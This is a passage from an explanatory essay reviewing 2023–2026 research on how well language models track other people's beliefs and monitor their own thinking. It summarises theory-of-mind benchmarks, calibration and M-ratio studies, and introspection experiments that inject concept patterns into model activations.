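GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI by the ordinary average of its ability scores, but less than a quarter of the way there by Fourati's score, which penalises imbalance between abilities. Fourati argues that the stricter score better reflects general intelligence because abilities depend on each other, as when reasoning relies on working memory. That is true of many tasks, but an agent can sometimes make up for a weak memory by keeping notes. How much to penalise imbalance therefore depends partly on how often such workarounds succeed and partly on how we choose to define "general".

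The figure of 24% also depends on how Fourati treats GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces each zero with one in a million. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's overall score would have been about 36%. If GPT-5 had scored 30% for memory storage, with everything else unchanged, its ordinary average would have risen by three points, but Fourati's score would have more than doubled, to about 55%. So most of the drop from 58% to 24% comes from one missing ability rather than from unevenness in general.

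GPT-4 also scored zero for memory storage. If every model in a factor analysis scored zero on a test, however, that test would have no effect on the factors, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. A study that compares models only with one another could therefore find a single factor behind all their differences and still miss an ability they all lack.

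## How well current models understand other minds

Researchers began testing language models for theory of mind in earnest in 2023, and the first results led to an argument about whether the tests measured it at all.

### The first tests and their loopholes

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models short stories like the one about Sally and her marble. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, he reported that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, while older models had failed. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman replied with *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (2023). In the story about the flatmate's keys, one such alteration would be to make the drawer out of glass. She could then see that it was empty, but a model that had only learned how these stories usually go would still predict that she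 would look there.

Later researchers gave models and people the same questions. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on several tests, including false beliefs, but had trouble recognising a faux pas. Winnie Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about as well as adults on questions about nested beliefs, meaning what one person thinks another person thinks. These results were impressive, but they didn't answer Ullman, because a model can match people on a test by using a method that fails when the test changes.

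Nested questions also have a loophole, which a team at Tsinghua University led by Shanshan You has measured. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a question can mention several people's beliefs without requiring anyone to keep them apart. One example is the question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks the keys are. If Amy moved the keys from the drawer to the hook while Ben was out, her own belief comes from the move, but her belief about Ben comes from the last time they both saw the keys in the drawer. Answering correctly then depends on keeping those two events apart. If Ben watched her move the keys, the move settles both beliefs, and anyone who knows where the keys are can answer correctly without thinking about Ben.

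For a question that runs through *k* people, let *s*₁ be the latest event that settles what the first person believes, *s*₂ the latest event that settles what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on. The question's effective order is the number of different events in that list:

r = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}|

The question is worded the same way in both cases, but *r* is 2 when Ben is out of the house and 1 when he is watching. By this measure, older tests were much easier than they looked. Hi-ToM, a widely used test of nested beliefs, has 120 fourth-order questions, but only 2.5% of them have an effective order of four. For 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location.

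The Tsinghua team then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer of belief depends on a different event. Four models from 2026 answered them without first writing out any reasoning:

| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
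| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

The small rises from fourth to fifth order probably don't mean much. The deepest belief in these stories is usually about one of the earliest locations, so a model that simply names an early location will sometimes be right.

People also struggled with the fourth- and fifth-order questions. In a small pilot study, they answered about 9% of them correctly, though they couldn't reread the stories. At fourth order, they correctly answered 41.7% of the questions with shortcuts but only 6.7% of those without, so the older tests overstated the abilities of people as well as models. A human-level general intelligence would therefore not need to track four layers of belief. The second-order scores are more worrying, because second-order beliefs come up whenever someone keeps a secret or plans a surprise party.

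On the half of the questions told as narratives, writing out its reasoning first raised GPT-6 Sol's fourth-order score to 42%. It did far better when it only had to turn each story into a list of events, recording who saw each one and who knew they had seen it, and a short fixed program looked up the answer. With this method, it scored 76% at fourth order and 90% at fifth on the same questions. So in most stories the model could work out who had seen what, and many of its errors must have come from mixing up the layers when it answered.

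### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

In everyday life, people usually need to consider only one layer of belief, but nobody prompts them to do it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 two-sentence stories, including the one about Mary and the mouldy Pringles that Hendrycks and colleagues used as a sample question. Each story comes with three questions. In Mary's case, the first is whether she is likely to be aware of the mould, which tests explicit theory of mind. The other two, which test applied theory of mind, are whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould and, once the model learns that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

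Several models answer the first question almost perfectly but do badly on the others. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, recognised the character's mental state in 99.4% of cases but predicted the behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. This gap is not visible in its overall score of 51.5%.

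Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Llama scored 28.9%, so it usually predicted what the characters would do if they knew the hidden fact. One possible reason is that writers seldom mention mould unless somebody is going to find it. Llama may have predicted that Mary would report the mould because that is how such stories usually go, even though Mary doesn't know about it.

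Saxena and colleagues consider two hypotheses. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action (missing capacity), or it may have the relevant knowledge but not use it when asked in the ordinary way (unused competence). They tried to distinguish between these by giving the model two kinds of help. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Training a few added weights on answered examples just before each question raised it to only 37.1%. Using both raised it to 69.7%.

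This recovery shows that ordinary questioning understates what the model can do. But, as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the model had the competence all along, because the help may have supplied some of what was missing. Reminding the model that Mary doesn't know about the mould removes much of the difficulty, since in ordinary life the hard part is often realising that her ignorance matters. Even with the reminder, the model was wrong more than a third of the time on a question with two possible answers.

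Adding answered examples to Llama's prompt improved its predictions of behaviour to 66.0%, but its judgements of whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A better understanding of Mary should have improved both, so the model may have picked up a pattern in the example answers instead. On a test in which people's mental states change over time, examples raised Llama's score from 19.7% to 32.6%, so it was still wrong about two thirds of the time. These remaining errors don't show that Llama lacks a capacity either, because some other kind of help might have worked.

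For two of the three models, training on the correct answers to nested-belief questions worked better than training on the text of the same stories, by 13.0 and 15.7 percentage points. Training to predict the story text gave no improvement. However, the training consisted of only three tiny adjustments before each question, so the comparison is a poor test of the argument from prediction, which is about training on trillions of tokens.

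All three models were small, with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, and the strongest recognised the mental state more than 95% of the time. But GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all did at least 30 percentage points worse at predicting behaviour. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, predicted behaviour best, scoring 84.1%. GPT-5 can also reason first, so this ability evidently isn't enough to predict behaviour well.

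Newer models haven't reliably done better. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 mostly small or inexpensive models on 891 of the SimpleToM questions. GPT-5.6-Luna, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 49.7% across the three kinds of question, while the much older Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.3%.

### When a belief has to guide an action

A stricter test than asking the model what Mary will do is to put it in a situation where it can succeed only by taking someone else's knowledge into account.

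In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) used a guessing game based on Schelling points, the choices people settle on when they must coordinate without communicating. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word. Suppose one is a baker and the other a carpenter, and the words are "bread", "saw", "table" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "table" is a natural choice because it relates to both. If only the baker knows both professions, the baker should pick "saw", because the carpenter has no reason to think of bread. If neither knows the other's profession, both should pick "time".

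Players who chose at random would agree on the intended word one time in 16. When only one player knew both professions, most of the 14 models scored 20–30%, usually because the better-informed player ignored what the other didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, scored nearly 100% when one or both players knew both professions. When neither did, even Gemini did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

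Gemini 3.1 Pro had two advantages, though. It generated the scenarios itself, including the words, so they were bound to suit its associations. It also played with a copy of itself, which made agreement easier than it would be with a stranger. These advantages make "nearly 100%" less impressive, but they don't explain why its success depended so much on who knew what.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can produce beliefs in other people without talking to them. For example, the model might have to make Olivia believe that the bedside clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. It could bring Olivia into the room, put the clock in the cupboard while she watches, send her away and then remove the clock. Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs that all have to hold at the end.

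GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, who had passed two simple practice tasks. People's performance varied less than the models' across the five settings, which included a hotel and a military base. Both people and models did better when the belief they had to produce was true.

Slater and colleagues also gave the models a version of each task that only required answering questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of passing a false-belief task by acting were about an eighth of its odds of passing by answering questions. At that ratio, a model that passed 80% of the question tasks would pass only about a third of the action tasks. GPT-5 showed no clear difference between the two versions. This is good evidence that the gap between answering and acting can close in a stronger model without anyone adding a special mechanism.

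The results look much worse when several models have to work together. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) placed agents in a simulated house, nearly always in teams of two or three. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows some things that the others don't, and can send only a few messages. One agent might know which table a bowl should go on but be unable to reach it. At the end, each agent also answers questions about what another agent knows. The researchers kept a task only if the agents could complete it when they all knew everything, so that a failure wouldn't simply mean they couldn't carry out the physical steps.

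On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models solved any task in all three attempts, though they answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. These figures use different standards, because success three times in a row is far harder than success in a single attempt. The table compares single attempts for the four models with complete results:

| Model | Standard tasks solved | Belief questions, standard | Hard tasks solved | Belief questions, hard |
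|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Average | 27.9% | 26.7% | 4.8% | 50.6% |

On the standard tasks, the models were about as good at acting on beliefs as at reporting them, and both Gemini models were better at acting. The gap between reporting and acting appears only on the hard tasks, which a coding agent generated mainly from examples that leading models had failed. Each task's belief questions depend on its goals, so the hard tasks also had different questions, which happened to be easier for the models. EnactToM therefore shows that there are many tasks on which models can't use what they know about their teammates, but not how common such tasks are.

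Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and found that 37 came from poor coordination over who knew what. In one task, an agent opened the fridge but never told the teammates whose success depended on knowing it. In another, the only agent who knew the right table used a message on someone who couldn't receive it, then sent an irrelevant fact to the one who could.

GPT-5 controlled everything that happened in Slater and colleagues' tasks, while the other characters only watched. An agent's partners in the simulated house act on their own and know things it doesn't, so it has to keep revising its idea of what they know. The house is much closer to office life, and this difference in setup probably explains most of the difference between the results.

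Models sometimes do well against an opponent that responds to them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who decides each day whether to work or shirk, while an employer run by an algorithm decides whether to inspect. The algorithm adapted to the employee's expectations. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, about the same as people, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged between 14.2 and 18.5. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and beat the human players.

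The weaker models earned much more when the prompt made them predict the employer's choice first. GPT-4.1's score, for example, rose from 18.5 to 27.8. Part of the gain must have come from something other than an understanding of the employer that the models already had but weren't using, because Gemini's score also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to score higher, and an employee who keeps switching is harder to exploit.

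### How the ability develops

Ordinary training might teach models only the crude rule that everyone looks for an object in its first location. Rivière, Jones and Trott looked for such shortcuts by testing two families of open models at many points during training (*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, 2026).

In each of their 192 stories, one character puts an object somewhere and another then moves it. The test measures which location the model assigns a higher probability to at the end. Overall, only the two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, did better than chance, and only late in pre-training. The smallest Olmo2 model never did, and neither did Pythia models similar in size to the Olmo2 models, which had trained on roughly a tenth as much text. So the ability needed both size and data, as a defender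 of scaling would expect of something that lowers the prediction loss only slightly.

However, these models' performance depended on how the last sentence was worded. After pre-training, they handled false beliefs better than chance when it began "Dave thinks the book is in the", but worse than chance when it began "Dave looks for the book in the". The gap between explicit and applied theory of mind was therefore present before the models were trained to answer questions. Later training on example answers and preferences considerably improved the 13-billion-parameter model's performance on the second kind of sentence.

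The word "thinks" also made the models more likely to attribute a false belief to Dave, even when he had watched the book being moved. Writers often say that someone "thinks" something when it may not be true, so the word is useful for predicting text, but it is a poor substitute for keeping track of what Dave saw. The largest model even gave different answers about what the character who had moved the book believed, depending on what Dave knew.

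Other evidence suggests models do form something more general than a collection of clues. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, compared theory of mind with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Someone who says "it's cold in here" may want you to shut the window, and to realise this you have to think about what she wants. Across 48 open models, scores on the two abilities correlated at 0.68, and larger models did better. A model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language ability did.

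That correlation could still come from a shared dependence on general reasoning, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked inside the models. They borrowed a method from brain imaging that compares activity during stories that require thinking about beliefs and similar stories that don't. The units that respond differently are candidates for a theory-of-mind network. They found what they call suggestive evidence that pragmatic reasoning relies on some of the same units. If this is confirmed, models reuse what they learn about minds across tasks, which would be hard to explain if they had only memorised how Sally stories end.

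### A society of thought

Reasoning models provide a different kind of evidence, because their chains of thought often sound like several people arguing. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this is a large part of why the models reason well. Their co-authors include Agüera y Arcas and Evans, who both expect intelligence to come from social interaction.

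The researchers collected answers to 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models built on the same foundations. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four kinds of conversational behaviour in each answer: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, bringing perspectives into conflict, and reconciling them. After controlling for the problem and answer length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. Most of these behaviours were more common on harder problems.

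Gemini also divided each answer among the voices it detected and described their personalities. In an answer to a chemistry problem, it found five voices, including a sceptical one that kept checking assumptions. To test this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 1,196 real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual number. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini would detect several voices in the work of one person who keeps changing her mind.

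They then tried to make a model's reasoning more conversational. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many patterns, or features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of thing. From 32,768 features in a small version of DeepSeek-R1, they chose one that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly where people are taking turns to speak. They amplified this feature while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. For example, with 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

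Amplifying the feature doubled the model's accuracy on 1,024 problems, from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8%. Amplification also increased all four conversational behaviours, along with checking results, going back to try something else, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

The effect is large, but conversation may not have caused it. Amplifying a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than amplifying a random feature of another kind, so most of the 28-point gain came from something specific to surprise. People who say "Oh!" while doing a sum have usually noticed a mistake, so amplifying the surprise feature may help mainly by making the model stop and check. In their statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute less than a quarter of the effect to the checking and planning they counted, but the rest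 could have come from anything they didn't measure.

In another experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to play Countdown through rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts between perspectives became more common in its text, though the reward did not depend on them. By step 120, the text had two recognisable voices, referred to together as "we".

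They also first trained some models on solutions written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue-trained version of this model reached 38% and the monologue-trained version 28%. With a Llama model of similar size, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The first model eventually caught up without this initial training, using conversational habits it had developed by itself.

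Kim and colleagues take no position on whether these voices are a simulated group or a single mind imagining a group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further in Import AI (2026), concluding that models must simulate a world to solve hard problems, "even including representations of other perspectives or other minds".

That conclusion conflates two meanings of "perspective". In Countdown, one voice suggests adding and another objects that the total will be too high, but both have the same numbers. Theory of mind is about people who know different things. Your flatmate's perspective matters because she hasn't seen the hook, whereas each voice in a chain of thought has access to everything the others have written. The experiments show that arguing with oneself is a useful way to search for an answer, and that rewarding correct answers is enough to teach it. One could test whether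 the same machinery models minds by amplifying the surprise feature while the model predicts what Mary will do about the mould.

### Why application lags

Ordinary training produces a good deal of theory of mind. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeed at tasks that smaller or older models fail, even though developers did not build a theory-of-mind module into either. This makes it hard to argue that developers need to design the basic ability in.

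The case for design is stronger when a model must use its understanding of other minds unprompted, especially with partners who have private knowledge. GPT-6 Sol did much better when events were recorded and a fixed program looked up the characters' beliefs, and a model that needs reminding of what a character knows could clearly benefit from automatic reminders. But the lookup program works because the stories contain definite events and a clear record of who saw them, whereas in a real office most of the difficulty is in working out what a colleague has noticed.

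The weakness may reflect what developers reward. When a model fixes a bug or proves a theorem, usually no one involved lacks information that the model has, so these tasks rarely meet Silver and colleagues' condition that the environment must require social intelligence. If this explanation is right, training agents in teams should close much of the gap without any new mechanism. Someone who thinks a mechanism is missing would expect the improvement to disappear with unfamiliar partners. EnactToM's generator could help test which view is right, because it can keep producing new tasks. Researchers could train agents on tasks with one set of restrictions on rooms and messages, then test them with new teammates and new restrictions.

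## How well current models know and control their own thinking

A model that recognises what Mary doesn't know may still mispredict what she will do. Similarly, a model may fail to use information about its own work. It may contain a good signal that an answer is unreliable but state the answer confidently anyway, or keep working long after it has solved the problem. Self-monitoring is harder to test than theory of mind because models are trained on many descriptions of doubt and can imitate them without checking their work.

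### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right and reports 90% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, because its confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the ten mistakes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe the opposite case, in which someone gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The calibration is poor, but the sensitivity, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is perfect. Anyone who spotted this pattern could correct the numbers, but no correction to the first model's numbers would reveal its mistakes, because it reports the same confidence for every answer.

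Comparing the sensitivity of two models is tricky, because it depends on how good they are at the task. In one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, a model reads a sentence and decides whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, treats the evidence from each sentence as a number. Intact and altered sentences each produce a bell curve of such numbers, and the two curves overlap. The model's skill, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

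d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model labels as altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences it labels as altered. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is z(0.84) − z(0.16) = 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2.0.

An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence, and would be most confident about sentences far from the point where it switches from one answer to the other. Meta-d′ is the d′ that such an observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the model actually gave. The M-ratio compares the two:

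M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If d′ is 2.0 and meta-d′ is 1.2, the M-ratio is 0.6. The model gets 84% of the sentences right, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who gets 73% right. Measured in d′ units, 40% of the available signal does not reach the confidence report.

Without this correction, skill can look like self-knowledge. Two ideal observers, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 2, both use all their evidence, so both have an M-ratio of 1. But if you pick one right and one wrong answer at random from each observer, the weaker observer will have been more confident in the right one 66% of the time, and the stronger observer 80%.

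Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on the missing-word task and two others, telling positive phrases from negative ones and telling speech from writing. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models used most but not all of the available signal. GPT-5's d′ on the missing-word task was more than double that of either other model, but its lead in M-ratio may have been too small to matter in practice.

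### Whether scale and post-training help

Models' self-knowledge looks weaker in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Most studies find that models are overconfident, small ones on nearly everything and large ones on hard questions. Unlike people, models struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how well they did. In debates that only one side could win, both models have claimed they were very likely to win. Models can predict better than chance which tasks they will succeed at, but their predictions don't improve as they get used to a task, and reasoning models predict no better than others. Models also ration effort badly, as Fan and colleagues found with their mathematics exams.

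Some of this may come from how researchers ask models for their confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, more than 75% of models' ratings fall on three numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 gives noticeably more informative ratings.

In most of the survey's comparisons, bigger models knew themselves better, as defenders of scaling would expect. For example, GPT-5 is about as good as people at reporting how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision, while GPT-4o wasn't. But the comparisons of size mainly used models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and commercial models whose size is secret. And in some families of reasoning models, the smallest was best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, perhaps because long chains of thought improve answers but make them harder to assess. The study behind this finding tested only tasks that involved manipulating digits.

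The evidence on post-training is less clear. Liu and colleagues cite an early version of a study by Cacioli (2026), *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, in which post-training seemed to lower a Llama model's M-ratio, especially on science questions. Cacioli has since withdrawn the M-ratios. The models had answered open-ended trivia questions, which don't offer two alternatives to choose between, so the analysis treated "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives. Both d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio was bound to be close to 1. In July 2026, Cacioli also corrected the automatic marking, which had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it didn't recognise right answers inside longer sentences.

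The corrected study measures how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness the model's confidence removes:

Information score = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the confidence, and I is the part that the confidence removes. If a model is right half the time, H is 1 bit, so confidence that removes 0.3 bits scores 0.3. Here confidence means the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, rather than anything it reported. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B:

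| Questions | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, all topics | 0.300 | 0.263 |
| TriviaQA, science and technology | 0.256 | 0.140 |
| TriviaQA, sports | 0.269 | 0.350 |
| Natural Questions | 0.145 | 0.157 |

Post-training made the signal slightly worse on one set of questions and slightly better on the other. The decline in science remains after the corrections, but so does an improvement in sports. These results come from one pair of small models, so they don't show what post-training does to the strongest models.

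The confidence signal is still useful. After post-training, Llama answered 58% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, but 83% of the half it was most confident about. Gemma-2, the most accurate of the four models at 63%, gained the least from the same selection, reaching 80%. So a more accurate model did not necessarily have more informative confidence.

### Games that don't ask for a confidence rating

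Animals can't report that they are unsure, so researchers let them skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they would get wrong. Ackerman (2025) adapted this idea to language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, because models describe uncertainty so easily that their descriptions may not be good evidence of it.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or hand it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model with access to its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it got wrong in an earlier test. But a model without that access could do much the same by handing over questions that would look hard to anybody. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, length, human difficulty ratings and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

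The relationship that remained was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it never exceeded 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation. Newer models generally did better. When Ackerman measured uncertainty by the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers, the best correlation rose to nearly 0.5. Habits learned in post-training may explain some of the low scores, since several models hardly ever delegated even when their teammate had answered everything correctly. Such a model might monitor its own knowledge quite well but fail to use that information to control its choices.

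Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered. The model is shown a question from the earlier test without the answer it gave, and is told that its answer was wrong. To give a different answer, it has to predict its first. In a neutral version, the model was told only that its answer had been lost in transmission. Some recent models changed their answers more often in the real game than in the neutral one, though the effect was modest. The models that did well were not the ones that did well at delegating.

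### Reporting activations that nobody has named

A stricter test is to ask a model about a state that has no everyday name. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) chose a direction in a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass along. They labelled sentences 1 or 0 according to how far each one pushed the activations in that direction. The model then had to label a new sentence after seeing up to a few hundred labelled examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

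The models did better with more examples, and best when the direction in their activations had a clear meaning, such as whether an action was moral. They could also write sentences that moved their activations towards a requested label. But they did much worse than an ideal reader of their activations would have. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of what happens inside them.

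However, a reader who knew nothing about the activations might also guess the labels. If sentences about kindness are labelled 1 and sentences about cruelty are labelled 0, the next sentence about kindness should be labelled 1. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained simple classifiers on the words alone, before the model had processed them in context. These classifiers matched or beat the models on directions without an obvious meaning. Singh and colleagues also constructed directions from shuffled moral labels, which removed the link with morality. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level they would reach by always giving the more common label.

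The same objection applies to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which presents preliminary evidence that models can report the strength of their own conflicting beliefs. For example, a model might know that the capital of France is Paris while the prompt contains evidence for Rome. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier given only the words "Paris" and "Rome" predicted the strength of the beliefs at least as well as the models did, possibly because beliefs involving familiar names are harder to change.

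Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) had a model repeat one sentence for 50 rounds so that the text could not serve as a clue. After each round, the model received a score from 0 to 100, which a classifier had calculated from the model's activations. The researchers told the model to maximise the score but not what it measured. They rewarded opposite directions in different sessions to test whether the activations would shift to match.

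In 45 of 120 comparisons, the results differed significantly in the rewarded direction, but every effect was small. In tests that rewarded positive or negative sentiment, activations often became more positive whichever was rewarded, and even when the scores were random. More than half of the 45 successes came from these sentiment tests, where high scores alone might have made the activations more positive. Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that failing such a hard task doesn't prove that a model lacks control. They tested only four open-weight models, none with more than 70 billion parameters.

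### Thoughts that researchers plant

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested whether a model could report a state he had planted in it. The results were first published in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). To find a pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations in a different conversation, in which he told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

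With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected thought about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Injecting the same patterns while the model answered unrelated questions didn't make it say "yes" more often, which rules out the possibility that injections just make it more likely to agree.

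In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's side of the conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident, but tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the word's pattern into the activations before that point. Because the visible text was the same in both cases, this suggests that the model drew on its earlier internal state.

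The two most capable Claude models did best at detecting injected thoughts, but among the others, more capable models did not reliably do better. Post-training mattered more than capability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the base version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The researchers also tested OLMo at successive stages of training. It could distinguish injections from ordinary trials only after preference training, which taught it to favour the better of two answers. Training on the better answers alone did not have this effect.

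Nobody had designed that training to produce introspection, so this is some evidence that the ability can arise as a by-product. Post-training may also hide it by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Removing the internal direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

However, a model may be able to detect a thought without identifying what it is about. Inside Gemma, some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) likewise found that large open models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common, concrete words.

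Singh and colleagues suspect that the models detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's original test, often reported an injected thought. Even when the models could answer that the prompt was the cause, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple program could also pass the original test by reporting tampering whenever the activations grew too large, without representing anything about its own thoughts. They couldn't repeat the experiment on the Claude models, whose activations are not accessible outside Anthropic.

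Their objection matters a lot for whether models have introspection like ours, but less for general intelligence, because even a crude signal that something is wrong could prompt a model to recheck its work. But noticing a planted pattern one time in five, after a warning that it might be there, is weak evidence that a model would notice an ordinary mistake in a proof.

### Changing course and stopping

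Models can adjust a simple decision when the prompt states the risk. Servajean and Servajean repeated their three tasks with a warning that one of the two answers was risky, and all three models generally became more reluctant to give that answer. GPT-5 changed the most consistently. For example, if a model with a d′ of 2.0 requires 0.6 standard deviations more evidence before it reports a missing word, its false alarms fall from 16% to about 5% and its hits fall from 84% to 66%. If it instead withdrew reports at random until its hits fell to 66%, its false alarms would fall only to about 12%, and its d′ would drop to about 1.6. In 23 of the 27 comparisons between prompts, d′ showed no clear change, so the models seem mostly to have given up their least certain reports.

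A long chain of thought is a harder test, because the model has to detect, without being told, that something should change. According to Liu and colleagues, models' activations often contain information about whether the model is likely to succeed, but models seldom use it to change what they do. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't detect how long its own reasoning was. When reasoning models reconsider an answer, their confidence often barely changes, so some of what looks like checking may just be a habitual way of writing. There is less evidence on how models change strategy, but the weaker models in the card-sorting test went back to rules that had already failed.

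Models also reason for longer than they need to. In one study in the survey, an added monitor checked for signs of reflection and ended the reasoning once it seemed sufficient. This shortened the reasoning by almost 35% with very little loss of accuracy. The information needed to stop earlier was evidently available, but the models had not used it.

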